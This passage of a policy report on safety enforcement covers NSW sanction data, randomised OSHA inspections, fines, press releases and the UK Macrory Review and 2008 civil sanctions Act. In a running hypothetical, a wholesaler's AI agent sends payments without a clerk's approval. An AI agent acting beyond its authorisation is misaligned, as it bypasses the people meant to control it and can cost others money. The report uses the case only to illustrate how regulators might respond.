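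Firms with many offences also distort the totals. The main analysis treats each sanction followed by another as a separate case, so a builder with ten notices can appear ten times. The Centre therefore divided firms by their past record. Among firms with no earlier sanctions, 47% had no further sanction after a prohibition notice and 43% after an improvement notice, a small difference that reverses the order in the main analysis. Prohibition notices still came last among firms with one to nine sanctions a year and among those with ten or more. Those categories are broad, though, and within each one prohibition notices presumably still went to the more dangerous sites.

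The Centre also notes that most repeats led only to an improvement notice, including 92% of those that followed a prohibition notice, and takes this as a sign that firms reoffend in minor ways. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because improvement notices made up 87% of all sanctions SafeWork NSW issued from 2014 onwards. A second sanction picked at random would therefore usually be one too.

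Some of the other figures on repeats look wrong. The Centre reports that 27% of the firms that reoffended after a prohibition notice were prosecuted. But SafeWork NSW successfully prosecuted only 162 firms between 2014 and 2017, while the yearly counts of firms with prohibition notices add up to about 3,300. If half of those reoffended, 27% would mean more than 400 prosecutions. The shares for prohibition notices also add up to well over 100%. A misplaced decimal point would explain both problems.

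The analysis has no comparison group of firms that broke the rules and received no sanction. It can rank the five sanctions by what happened afterwards, but it can't show that any of them reduced reoffending. So the Centre's broader conclusion that the current approach "effectively reduces reoffending" doesn't follow from these numbers.

### The good record of prosecutions and undertakings

The results for prosecutions and undertakings come from very few firms. SafeWork NSW issued improvement notices to thousands of firms every year, but by the end of 2017 it had accepted only 34 undertakings, out of 67 applications, so ten percentage points on the undertakings curve is three or four firms.

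The prosecution data begin in March 2014, so the Centre could follow prosecuted firms for less than four years, compared with up to six for notices. The lowest point on the prosecution curve comes 1,171 days after the sanction. Only firms prosecuted before mid-October 2014 could be followed that long, and there were 62 successful prosecutions in all of 2014.

Timing also makes prosecution look better than it should, because the period after a conviction starts much later than the period after a notice. An inspector can issue a prohibition notice on the day of the visit, when the site is at its worst. Court cases often take years, according to the Centre, so by the time a firm is convicted it may have replaced the machine, changed the manager and had several more visits.

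Firms that get an undertaking have volunteered for one, and the regulator has judged them suitable. Undertakings are not available for the most serious offences, which involve reckless conduct, and some Australian regulators also refuse them to firms with a poor attitude. Given this selection, the firms' good behaviour afterwards is not very surprising. None of the firms with an undertaking and no earlier sanctions reoffended.

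Still, after about three years, 30% of prosecuted firms had received another sanction, compared with more than 60% of firms with an improvement notice. Small numbers alone are unlikely to explain that difference. Some of it may be a real effect of going to court, but these records can't show how much.

### What firms told the interviewers

The Centre also interviewed people responsible for safety at eleven New South Wales businesses. Three of the businesses had been prosecuted, three had given an undertaking, three had received a penalty notice and two had no record of enforcement. Interviews at so few businesses can show how sanctions can work inside a firm, but not how often they work that way.

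Firms with an undertaking valued it because their money went into future safety instead of a court fine. They credited undertakings with improving both the practice that had gone wrong and the wider safety culture, through new systems, engineering and training. The threat that the regulator would return to prosecution helped keep them working on these improvements. Some of the prosecuted firms would have liked an undertaking too, and one thought regular contact with the regulator would have done more good than a fine.

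Undertakings also had drawbacks. Interviewees said they took about as much money and effort for minor breaches as for serious ones. One prosecuted firm decided against proposing an undertaking after its lawyers advised that it would cost more than the penalty and that the regulator might not accept it. Negotiations could also take months. One business pointed out that a firm might delay safety spending until its undertaking took effect, so that the spending would count towards it. Workers would be less safe during the delay.

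Some interviewees said that little had changed in their workplace after a court case, because the firm had already spent the money it had set aside for safety. Others said that prosecution could push firms to hide breaches. Both complaints serve firms' interest in avoiding fines, and they come from only three prosecuted businesses. But they are hard to reconcile with the survival analysis, in which prosecuted firms had the best record. If a fine can use up the safety budget, a clean record may partly reflect a lack of inspections or hidden breaches. Or the three firms may just be unusual. A regulator can reduce the risk that a fine takes money from repairs by ordering the repair as well, so that the firm has to do both.

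Some firms said they used notices as a list of things to fix. Others said they investigated more deeply when an incident was repeated, and changed their systems as a result. Businesses also emailed their builders and subcontractors about the outcome of a breach, and overheard subcontractors making Becker's calculation, deciding that another fine would cost too much for the practice to be worth continuing.

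### Hearing about other firms

People heard about enforcement mostly by word of mouth, through employees, subcontractors and suppliers. They talked more about the accident, or about the regulator investigating, than about the size of the fine. Few knew that the regulator publishes case details on its website, and large firms were reluctant to share such stories for fear of harming their reputation. Even so, some interviewees said hearing about a case made them check their own equipment for the same hazard.

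Responses to prosecution also vary with firm size. Jamieson and colleagues (2010), in a study covered by Safe Work Australia's review, interviewed prosecuted and unprosecuted employers in New South Wales and Victoria and found that prosecutions had a small deterrent effect on other firms. The effect was stronger in large companies, which sometimes had specialists who could read a judgment and work out what it meant for their own plant. Small employers often knew of a case only from a newspaper and tended to see prosecution as another threat to the business rather than a lesson.

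Court hearings do not make it easy for other firms to learn from a prosecution. Johnstone (2003), as the same review describes, studied safety cases in the magistrates' courts of Victoria. Fines averaged 21.6% of the maximum, and magistrates imposed good behaviour bonds in 17% of convictions. The hearings concentrated on the exact events that led to the injury and neglected the way the firm organised its work, so a manager elsewhere could easily conclude that the case was about an isolated act of carelessness.

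General deterrence from a single case looks modest, especially among small firms. It depends on someone hearing about the case, recognising the hazard and knowing what to do about it. Publishing the penalty without explaining the fault only helps people hear about the case.

### Separating the sanction from the firm

Regulators' own impressions are not enough to show which sanctions work. All four Australian regulators that answered a survey by the Centre considered their approach effective, whether they thought it more or less punitive than the others'. They cited falls in deaths and compensation claims, which could have many causes.

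Some of the problems in the New South Wales study come from poor record-keeping that a regulator could fix cheaply. If each sanction carried a code for the visit, the site and the hazard, an analyst could count three notices from one afternoon as a single event. If the regulator also logged visits where inspectors found nothing wrong, the analyst could work out breaches per visit, so a firm would no longer look worse just because inspectors visited it more often. With injury records, the analyst could also tell whether workers were safer. The Centre suggests combining several sources of data to catch firms that close and reopen under a new name, which its own analysis would have missed. It also recommends accounting for business size and industry.

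Better records would still not remove the selection effect. Inspectors may base their choice of sanction partly on dangers that are never recorded, and no statistical adjustment can correct for those. Analysts need to compare similar firms that received different sanctions for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were.

Differences between inspectors may help show whether notices reduce injuries. The Centre found that some SafeWork NSW teams issue more notices than others. Suppose a regulator assigns visits by rota, and one inspector stops work on 20% of them while a colleague on the same rota does so on 5%. Over enough visits, both will see much the same mix of firms. If the firms the stricter inspector visited then have fewer injuries, the extra stop orders are a likely cause. The method fails if managers send the stricter inspector to the worst sites, or if that inspector also gives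 better advice.

Regulators could also assign follow-up visits at random, so that every sanctioned firm had the same chance of one whatever its first sanction was. This experiment would not require anyone to leave a dangerous scaffold in use. American researchers have already benefited from something similar, because their safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random.

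## Inspections, fines and press releases in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the regulator that chose some workplaces at random, enforces safety law directly in 29 states, while the other 21, including California, run their own programmes. Johnson (2017), in a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, counts 75,000 federal and state inspections in 2016, which covered less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces that inspectors are responsible for. An inspector who finds a breach normally issues a citation, sets a fine and makes the firm fix the problem, so American studies of fines nearly always measure the combined effect of a fine and a repair order.

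### Inspections by lottery

California's regulator picks some firms in high-injury industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not picked, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, a firm's injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of its injuries fell by 26%. The paper appears to print its confidence intervals in logarithms. In percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for the number of injuries and from 8% to 40% for the cost. The inspections probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that they led to lost jobs, lower sales, worse credit ratings or closures.

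This wasn't quite a randomised trial. The researchers knew which firms the regulator had picked but didn't have the list it had picked them from, so they built a comparison group from firms in the same industry and region with at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms that the lottery had selected. For these reasons, CLEAR's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review by a research service of the US Labor Department, rates the study's evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

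The benefit took years to appear. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, a review for the medical research network Cochrane, recalculated the Californian results by length of follow-up. Injuries at inspected firms were 2% lower than at the others in the short term, 13% lower after about two years and 23% lower after about four. Only the last figure was statistically significant. This pattern makes sense if firms respond by changing their training and equipment, which takes time. A study that stops after a year could easily miss the benefit.

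The same three researchers later studied a better lottery. Under a federal programme called Site-Specific Targeting, OSHA listed workplaces outside construction with very high injury rates, typically two to four times the national average. For many of them, a random draw decided whether OSHA would inspect them that year. This time the researchers knew which workplaces had not been drawn as well as which had, 13,251 in total between 2001 and 2010, and they publicly registered their analysis in advance.

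That analysis gave a much weaker result, according to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. Over the inspection year and the next three years, workplaces that the lottery picked had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if inspections did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fourteen. But the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% fall.

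The 3% and 9% estimates come from the same lotteries, and much of the gap between them comes from what they measure. The 3% covers every workplace the lottery picked, although OSHA inspected only about 80% of them. Counting only the inspected workplaces raises the figure to 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Over the following three years, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the draw. Inspection rates in the two groups therefore differed by only 56 percentage points, and dividing 3% by that difference gives a little over 5%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the longer follow-up and from how the published paper handles the timing of inspections.

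The 3% figure is statistically safer because the researchers committed to the method before they saw the results. The 9% figure is closer to what a regulator wants to know, which is how inspected workplaces compare with uninspected ones. Inspections look cheap on either figure. OSHA spent about $3,400 on each one, so it paid between $1,400 and $4,300 to prevent a serious injury, not counting what the firms spent on repairs.

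Other studies found smaller effects. In a Canadian trial with 1,402 firms, covered by the Cochrane review, injury rates after 21 months were about the same at inspected workplaces as in the comparison group. But 22% of the comparison group also had inspections, and the follow-up may have been too short. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared American workplaces on either side of the injury rate above which OSHA targeted them. Targeted workplaces had fewer serious cases, but only in the following year and mostly in manufacturing. This timing is nearly the reverse of that in California, and nobody has explained the difference convincingly.

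Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, randomly divided 2,520 workplaces into three groups. One received a letter saying that its injury rate was high, another received the letter and an inspection, and the third received neither. They found no statistically significant effect of either treatment on injuries or later violations. But the trial could rule out only large effects, such as letters cutting injuries by more than 22% or inspections by more than 40%. Earlier research suggested effects of about 2% for letters and 3% for inspections, so this trial could not reliably tell a useful warning letter from a useless one.

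The most recent review, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), gives a larger estimate. It combined twelve studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces. That average isn't very informative, because chance explains almost none of the variation between the studies' results, and Schubert and colleagues advise caution. The two newest studies, including the federal lottery study, gave a reduction of 11%. Studies with better comparison groups generally find smaller effects, so a reduction of 4% to 10% over several years seems a fair guess for a dangerous workplace.

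Violation counts can also be misleading because workplaces can hide violations during an inspection. In one Canadian study in the Cochrane review, workers and supervisors staged perfect compliance until the inspector left. Injury counts are harder to fake during a visit, but most come from the firms themselves, and an inspection could make a firm report more or fewer injuries.

### Where to send the inspectors

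OSHA sent its inspectors to the workplaces with the worst records. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), an essay by the researchers behind the federal study, points out two problems with this approach. A workplace with a bad record may no longer be dangerous, and the most dangerous workplaces are not necessarily the ones where an inspection would help most.

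Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent at each site. By choosing the sites with the highest predictions, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with its inspections. It would have done nearly as well by choosing the sites where the model predicted the most injuries. A regulator that can't estimate the benefit of its inspections could therefore get most of the gain by forecasting harm better. It would still need thousands of past injury records to train the model, which a new regulator doesn't have.

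Regulators also have to decide whether to return to the same firms or visit new ones. The Cochrane review reports that a firm's first inspection improved compliance more than later ones did, especially in small firms, and that in large firms inspections after the sixth had no measurable added effect. *Are OSHA Health Inspections Effective?* (1990), which covers manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1983, also found that the first health inspection had the strongest effect. Longer inspections probably don't help either. These findings favour spreading inspections across many firms.

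OSHA may soon be able to carry out fewer inspections. Schubert and colleagues report that the current US government has closed some OSHA offices, and that a bill to abolish the agency is back in Congress.

### Does a fine add anything?

*The Declining Effects of Osha Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2005) analyses injuries in American manufacturing plants, and *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) analyses those at smaller manufacturers in Pennsylvania. The table shows how much injuries that led to lost work time fell after an inspection that ended in a penalty.

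| Study | Period | Fall in injuries after an inspection with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1979–85 | 19% |
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1987–91 | 11% |
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1992–98 | 1% (not significant) |
| Haviland and colleagues | 1998–2005 | 19–24% a year for two years |

Haviland and colleagues found no such effect for inspections without penalties, or in workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees. Gray and Mendeloff also found that, across the whole period they studied, inspections with penalties had a larger effect than those without.

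Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain why the effect of inspections had almost vanished by the 1990s, a decline that appeared in nearly every subgroup they checked. A few years later, the estimated effect in Pennsylvania was back at the old level. Haviland and colleagues took this as a sign that inspections had become more effective again, which is possible, but they used different data from a single state. The Cochrane reviewers put the reduction in the Pennsylvania study at only 7% in the short term and nothing after that. The estimates depend too much on who does the analysis for a regulator to use them to predict how much a fine will improve safety.

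Comparing inspections that ended in a fine with those that didn't has a more basic problem. Inspectors fine firms when they find violations, and a firm with no violations has nothing to fix, so an inspection can't make it much safer. Inspections may therefore seem to work only when they end in a penalty because those are the ones that found something to fix. Inspectors also tend to visit firms after a bad year for injuries, and a bad year is often followed by a more normal one whatever the inspector does.

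Evidence from pollution control partly avoids this problem. According to Johnson's draft, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied how fines by the US Environmental Protection Agency affected other plants in the same state. Inspections that led to a fine substantially reduced the statewide rate of violations, while those without a fine had no detectable effect. The other plants had not been visited or ordered to make repairs, so the fine itself, or the news of it, is a more likely cause. This is good evidence that fines work as general deterrence, though it concerns water pollution rather than machine guards.

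Two systematic reviews of much the same workplace literature described it very differently. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, sorted 43 studies into nine groups and found strong evidence in three. Their employer, the Institute for Work & Health, adds in *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries* that there is strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and equally strong evidence that inspections without penalties don't. Mischke and colleagues included 23 studies, graded the evidence as low to very low, and called the effect of fines uncertain.

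The disagreement is mainly about how to grade evidence. Mischke and colleagues used a system from medicine that initially grades every non-randomised study as "low", and they had only two randomised ones. Tompa and colleagues used a "best-evidence" method, which drops the weaker studies and then judges what the rest show. The stricter grade seems more appropriate here because, although most of these studies are careful, they share a flaw that agreement between them doesn't remove.

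Mischke and colleagues found that citations and penalties consistently seemed to help small firms in the short term, but they found no lasting benefit and no benefit in large firms. In an older study, plants that received citations had about 24 fewer injuries soon afterwards than plants that did not, but by the medium term the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Mischke and colleagues also found no usable studies on warnings, prosecutions or closures, so the strongest body of research on safety enforcement doesn't show whether stopping work makes a firm safer afterwards.

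Inspections seem to affect more than the particular fault an inspector writes down. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the black box*, found that citations reduced injuries related to the standard a firm had broken, but inspections also reduced a wider range of injuries. They suggest that managers started paying more attention to safety in general. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?*, found the largest gains after citations for missing protective equipment, and concluded that some inspections lead managers to do more than the rules require. The English hairdressers fixed only what the inspector pointed out, perhaps because their businesses were too small to have a manager with time to think about safety more broadly.

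### The size of the fine

There is even less evidence on whether bigger fines work better than on whether fines work at all. None of the studies in the Cochrane review described how much money was at stake, but two of them, by the economist David Weil, compared higher with lower penalties. Higher penalties went with better compliance in woodworking, where most of the firms were small, but not in large construction firms.

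Schubert and colleagues cite three studies in which enforcement became more effective when penalties were high but not when they were low. They also cite an American study that instead supports frequent visits over heavy fines. It found fewer deaths at work in states with more inspections and advisory visits, but not in states with higher average penalties.

*The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2021) found that firms were more likely to break a standard again if violations of it had drawn higher initial penalties. This may not be evidence against large fines, because OSHA knows about a violation only when an inspector cites it, and inspectors may look harder for breaches of the standards they consider most dangerous. Mendeloff and colleagues also raise this explanation. The same problem made prohibition notices look ineffective in New South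 Wales.

The most detailed recent work on the size of fines, *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025), studies their effects on firms rather than on injuries. It matched plants that were fined after a surprise OSHA inspection with very similar plants that were inspected but not fined. It split fines into low and high at the average, $100 per worker.

After a low fine, employment rose by around 5% compared with unfined plants, and the chance of closure halved, falling by about half a percentage point. After a high fine, employment fell by roughly 1% and closures rose by 70%. The low-fine figures imply that only about 1% of plants were closing anyway, so that rise is less than one percentage point. High-fine plants also had to pay new recruits 4.4% more, which Watson attributes to damage to their reputation among workers.

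Watson explains how a fine could help a firm. Managers have hundreds of standards to follow and misjudge many of the costs and benefits, so they neglect some repairs that would have paid for themselves through fewer absences and compensation claims. An inspector who orders one of these repairs helps the firm. A fully informed firm making a calculation like Becker's would leave only unprofitable repairs undone, so an inspector who forced it to make them would always hurt it.

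According to Watson, a regulator needs only a small fine, or possibly just a visit, when the repair is cheap and useful to the firm, but a large fine when the repair is expensive and mostly benefits other people. On building sites, for example, a firm can usually protect workers from lead just by laundering contaminated clothing, and the average fine for lead violations is $12 per worker. Protecting them from methylene chloride takes air filters, monitoring and medical checks, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker.

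High fines did not necessarily cause the closures that followed them. The average OSHA fine is roughly $5,000, which would not close many plants. Repair costs, bad publicity and problems the plant already had are more likely causes. OSHA sets fines partly by the danger to workers, and a plant with very dangerous violations may have other problems that matching on its records can't capture.

A sharp increase in the maximum fine would be a better test. In August 2016 OSHA raised its maximum for a serious violation from $7,000 to $12,471 and its maximum for a repeated or wilful one from $70,000 to $124,709, as Mondaq's *OSHA and MSHA increase penalties for workplace safety violations* (2016) reported. Both maximums rose by 78%, but researchers don't seem to have published an evaluation of the effect. An evaluation would be difficult because the new maximums took effect on the same day for every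 employer under federal OSHA, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and because most fines were already well below the old limits. A higher maximum changes what firms expect to pay only if inspectors also raise the ordinary fines.

The workplace evidence leans slightly towards certainty of enforcement over severity of penalties. A first inspection seems to matter more than a fifth, and the studies of inspections are more consistent than the studies of fine size. The case for large fines rests mostly on a few studies in which small fines had no effect.

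Combining measures may work better than making any one of them harsher. Schubert and colleagues describe two studies in which firms took more safety measures when managers had an advisory session after the inspection. They also cite the American study of workplace deaths, which found that inspections with advisory visits might have prevented more deaths than inspections alone. They suggest combining advice with the prospect of severe penalties. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, although none of these studies tested the pyramid as a whole.

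### Press releases

A newspaper story about a fine can reach hundreds of firms besides the one fined. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. In April 2009, a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, received a $73,275 penalty, and the local paper ran the story the same day. The release listed missing guardrails and improper wiring.

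*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cut-off to measure how publicity affects other firms. An employer with a penalty just above $40,000 is much like one with a penalty just below it, except that only the first got into the newspaper. If nearby firms behave differently after these two inspections, publicity is the likely reason. Comparing all places that had a press release with those that didn't would have been misleading, because offices publicise the worst offenders, and these may cluster in more dangerous places. OSHA never announced the cut-off publicly, so firms couldn't bargain to stay under it, but inspectors could have known it, and one who wanted publicity might have pushed a penalty above the cut-off.

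After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, or 1.7 fewer per workplace in the 2017 draft. The effect was weaker further away but still visible up to 50 kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson teaches. Injuries also fell. By comparison, *The role of inspection sequence in compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010) found that violations fell by 28% to 48% after a plant's first inspection. Firms therefore seem to have improved more after reading about a neighbour's inspection than after being inspected themselves.

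Johnson's best-known result is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. This number is much less certain than the 73%. It was "at least 40" in the 2017 draft, and it depends on assumptions about how many firms a release reaches. Johnson told Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020) that one assumption was that OSHA makes about 311 inspections of other firms in the same industry within 31 miles after a release. The calculation appears to add up small improvements at many workplaces for each release, but to count only the improvement at the inspected workplace for each inspection. If inspections also make nearby firms more careful, the calculation overstates the advantage of publicity.

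OSHA also can't replace inspections with press releases, because it has nothing to publicise until an inspector has visited and imposed a large fine. The two work together, so a regulator that has paid for an inspection should publicise the findings.

Another weakness is that researchers see violations only at workplaces that inspectors visit. If a press release leads to more complaints, and so to more inspections of bad workplaces, compliance will look worse than it is. If inspectors go to safer workplaces instead, it will look better than it is. Johnson discusses this problem in the online appendix to the published paper. The fall in accidents is useful evidence because a serious accident brings an inspector whether or not there was a press release.

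### Why publicity worked only in some places

Firms improved after a press release about a neighbour only where unions were strong. Johnson measured union strength by whether a state had a "right-to-work" law, which stops unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees, and by the share of workers in the county who belonged to a union. On both measures, firms in strong-union areas improved a lot, even if their own workers had no union.

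Johnson's preferred explanation is that employers fear how their workers will react. Workers don't know everything about the dangers of their jobs. In an earlier experiment by Viscusi and O'Connor, workers who learned about the hazards of their job wanted higher wages and were more likely to quit. A press release gives local workers that kind of information, but they also need some power to act on it, which they get from a union or the possibility of joining one. A manager who reads about a neighbouring firm in the newspaper can conclude that installing guardrails would cost less than facing an angry workforce.

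Managers in right-to-work states didn't respond to publicity, and two other explanations of how it works don't easily account for that. Publicity could remind managers that inspectors exist, since many have never met one, but the reminder should frighten managers in right-to-work states just as much. It might also drive away customers. Starbucks ended its relationship with a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised violations there. But customers can leave a supplier anywhere in the country, so their reactions don't easily explain the union pattern.

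That pattern is only a correlation. Areas with strong unions differ from others in their industries, politics and newspapers, and any of these could make publicity more effective. In older work, Gray and Mendeloff found that inspections reduced injuries more in plants without a union, which seems to conflict with this pattern. Perhaps union plants already have someone who notices hazards, so an inspector adds less, while publicity gives the union something to bargain with. That would make the two findings compatible, but nobody has tested it directly.

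Employers seem to dislike publicity more than fines. According to the Duke summary, a former head of OSHA said that company lawyers reported their clients worried more about being named in a press release than about being fined. The 4.4% pay premium that Watson found after high fines also suggests that a bad reputation costs employers money, though Watson's plants are a different group and the fines and the publicity came at the same time.

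OSHA's press releases reached more people than the New South Wales regulator's website did, because OSHA sent them to the newspaper that local managers and workers already read. The releases also described the violations, so a manager could check for the same ones.

OSHA still issues press releases. Its list for the Philadelphia region includes citations for two employers over a 2025 explosion at a Pennsylvania coke works. But publicity probably has less effect now than it did in 2009. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published study, notes that local coverage made the releases more effective, and that both local news and unions have been in decline. Johnson suggested that social media might do some of this publicising, since workers at companies such as Starbucks and Google already use it to expose bad practices, but left the question to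 future research.

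## The Macrory Review and British civil sanctions

An American safety inspector's citation can lead to a fine without a criminal case. In Britain, HSE has to prosecute a firm and win before the firm can be fined. Most British regulators were in the same position in 2005, when the government asked Richard Macrory, a professor of environmental law, to review the sanctions available to 56 national regulators and 468 local authorities. His report led to a 2008 law that lets some regulators fine firms, order repairs and halt activities themselves, without a criminal prosecution. These are called civil sanctions.

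### Too much prosecution, and fines that left a profit

*Regulatory Justice* (Macrory, 2006) described an enforcement pyramid whose middle was nearly empty. Each year the regulators in the review sent at least 400,000 warning letters, issued at least 145,000 notices and brought at least 25,000 prosecutions. Few could impose their own fines. Of 60 regulators in an earlier government review, only 15 could, and most of those could charge only small fixed amounts.

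Prosecution was often out of proportion to the breach. Many regulatory offences require no intent, so a careful firm that made one mistake faced the same criminal process as a firm that broke the law on purpose. Prosecution was also slow. The Environment Agency, which polices pollution in England, took an average of seven months to start proceedings after discovering a breach. Regulators often did nothing when they thought prosecution was too expensive or too harsh. Macrory used the term "compliance deficit" for the resulting known but unpunished breaches.

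When regulators did prosecute, the fine could be smaller than the profit. One court fined an Oxfordshire man £30,000 for abandoning 184 drums of toxic waste. He had taken £58,000 to dispose of them, and the authorities spent £167,000 incinerating them. A small waste company paid a £25,000 fine after saving £250,000 by running without a licence for two years. In Becker's formula, the fine (F) was a tenth of the gain (g), so the company would have profited even if it had been certain of getting caught.

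The Environment Agency chose those two cases to make a point, and they are probably among the worst. Average fines were less extreme but still low, at about £5,000 for the Agency's convictions and £6,855 for HSE's, or £12,642 if HSE's seventeen fines above £100,000 are included. These averages don't account for how much the firms had gained, so they don't prove that most fines were smaller than the gains.

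### Six aims for a sanction, seven demands on regulators

Macrory set out six aims for sanctions, which he called penalties principles, and left regulators to decide how much each one matters in a given case. The right-hand column applies them to the hypothetical wholesaler whose AI agent sent payments without a clerk's approval.

| A sanction should aim to | For the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Change the offender's behaviour | The regulator orders a check that blocks unapproved payments |
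| Remove any financial gain | The penalty includes the £100,000 the firm saved by leaving the check out |
| Suit the particular offender and problem | A firm that misread the rule gets advice, and one that hid the stored password faces prosecution |
| Be proportionate to the offence and the harm | Two stray £50 payments cost the firm far less than an emptied account |
| Restore the harm, where appropriate | The firm repays anyone who lost money |
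| Deter future breaches | Other wholesalers hear about the penalty and check their own agents |

The second aim, removing the gain from an offence, and the sixth, deterring future offences, lead to very different fines. Taking back £100,000 from the wholesaler removes its profit if the regulator catches it. If the chance of being caught is one in twenty, deterring the wholesaler would take the £2 million fine from Becker's formula, which few people would call proportionate. Macrory did not rank the aims, so each regulator has to resolve this conflict itself.

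In return for new powers, Macrory wanted regulators to publish an enforcement policy, which only 17 of the 56 national regulators had done, and to justify their choice of sanctions to ministers and Parliament every year. He also wanted them to disclose which firms they acted against and how they calculated each penalty. After issuing a notice, they should revisit the firm to check that it had complied, choosing firms at random if they couldn't visit them all. Such random checks would have removed one of the biggest flaws in the New South Wales data. Regulators should measure outcomes, such as whether firms complied, as well as counting notices. To avoid perverse incentives, inspectors should have no targets or bonuses linked to fines, and the regulator should not keep the money.

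Macrory did let regulators recover their costs, so HSE's Fee for Intervention would pass that test, at least on paper.

### The tools in the 2008 Act

Parliament enacted most of the review's proposals in Part 3 of the *Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008*. A regulator gets powers under Part 3 only when a minister makes an order, approved by both Houses, giving it particular tools for particular offences. The UK government made such an order for environmental offences in 2010, which is why the Environment Agency has the longest experience of using the full set.

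| Tool | What it does | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed monetary penalty | Fines the firm a set amount | Proof of an offence beyond reasonable doubt |
| Variable monetary penalty | Fines the firm an amount the regulator decides | Proof of an offence beyond reasonable doubt |
| Compliance notice | Orders steps so that the offence doesn't continue or recur | Proof of an offence beyond reasonable doubt |
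| Restoration notice | Orders the firm to put things back as they were | Proof of an offence beyond reasonable doubt |
| Stop notice | Bans an activity until the firm has taken stated steps | Reasonable belief that it involves an offence and is causing, or seriously risks, grave harm |
| Enforcement undertaking | Makes the firm's promise to put things right binding | Reasonable grounds to suspect an offence |

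Macrory recommended the civil standard of proof for penalties, which requires only that a breach be more likely than not. Parliament chose the criminal standard instead. The Environment Agency therefore investigates as if it were going to court, following the police rules on evidence and the Crown Prosecution Service's test for whether a case is strong enough, according to the Agency's *Annex 1* (2025). This protects firms, but it also loses much of the saving in time and money that civil penalties were supposed to bring. An HSE inspector can require a guard on a machine based only on an opinion that the firm is breaking the law, while the Agency needs criminal proof to issue a compliance notice, which does much the same job.

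Before imposing a penalty or ordering repairs, the regulator must send the firm a notice of intent stating its grounds. For a variable penalty or an order, the firm then has at least 28 days to object. The firm can appeal the final decision to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to many kinds of official decision, or to another specialist tribunal, but not to an ordinary court. It can argue that the regulator got the facts or the law wrong or acted unreasonably, and it can also challenge the amount of a variable penalty.

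Using one sanction can also rule out another. Once a firm has received a variable penalty, it can't be convicted of the same offence, even if the harm later turns out to be much worse than anyone knew. After an undertaking or a compliance notice alone, the firm can still be prosecuted if it fails to comply. More oddly, a regulator that has imposed a fixed penalty can't then serve a stop notice over the same act. A regulator that fined the wholesaler £300 on Monday could not halt those payments on Tuesday. The enforcement pyramid relies on regulators starting with small sanctions, and an AI law that copied this rule would discourage them from doing so.

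### Stopping an activity, and allowing it again

Stop notices cover more kinds of harm than HSE's prohibition notices. They apply to serious harm to human health, the environment and the financial interests of consumers, so a regulator could use one against a system that was draining people's savings. But a stop notice also requires a suspected offence, while a prohibition notice needs only a risk of serious injury. A regulator with only stop notices could not halt an AI system that did something dangerous if no existing law made it a crime.

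The regulator doesn't have to send a notice of intent before it serves a stop notice, and ignoring a stop notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The notice must list the steps that would remove or reduce the harm. Once the firm has taken them, the regulator must issue a completion certificate, which ends the ban. The firm can apply for the certificate at any time, the regulator must decide within 14 days, and the firm can appeal a refusal.

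An open-ended suspension leaves a firm guessing about what will satisfy the regulator, and the certificate largely solves that problem. The list of steps would be hard to write for an AI system. A regulator can easily check within 14 days that a firm has fitted a new valve, but checking that a model will no longer help with attacks on computer networks is much harder, because nobody can test every request a user might make.

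The Act also requires any order that creates a stop notice power to provide compensation for losses the notice causes, though ministers can limit it to certain cases and kinds of loss. The environmental order limits it, broadly, to unreasonable decisions, and a decision can be wrong without being unreasonable. Under that test, Chevron would probably have received nothing for the prohibition notice on its helideck stairs, because the inspector saw badly corroded metal and had good reason to worry, whatever the laboratory found later.

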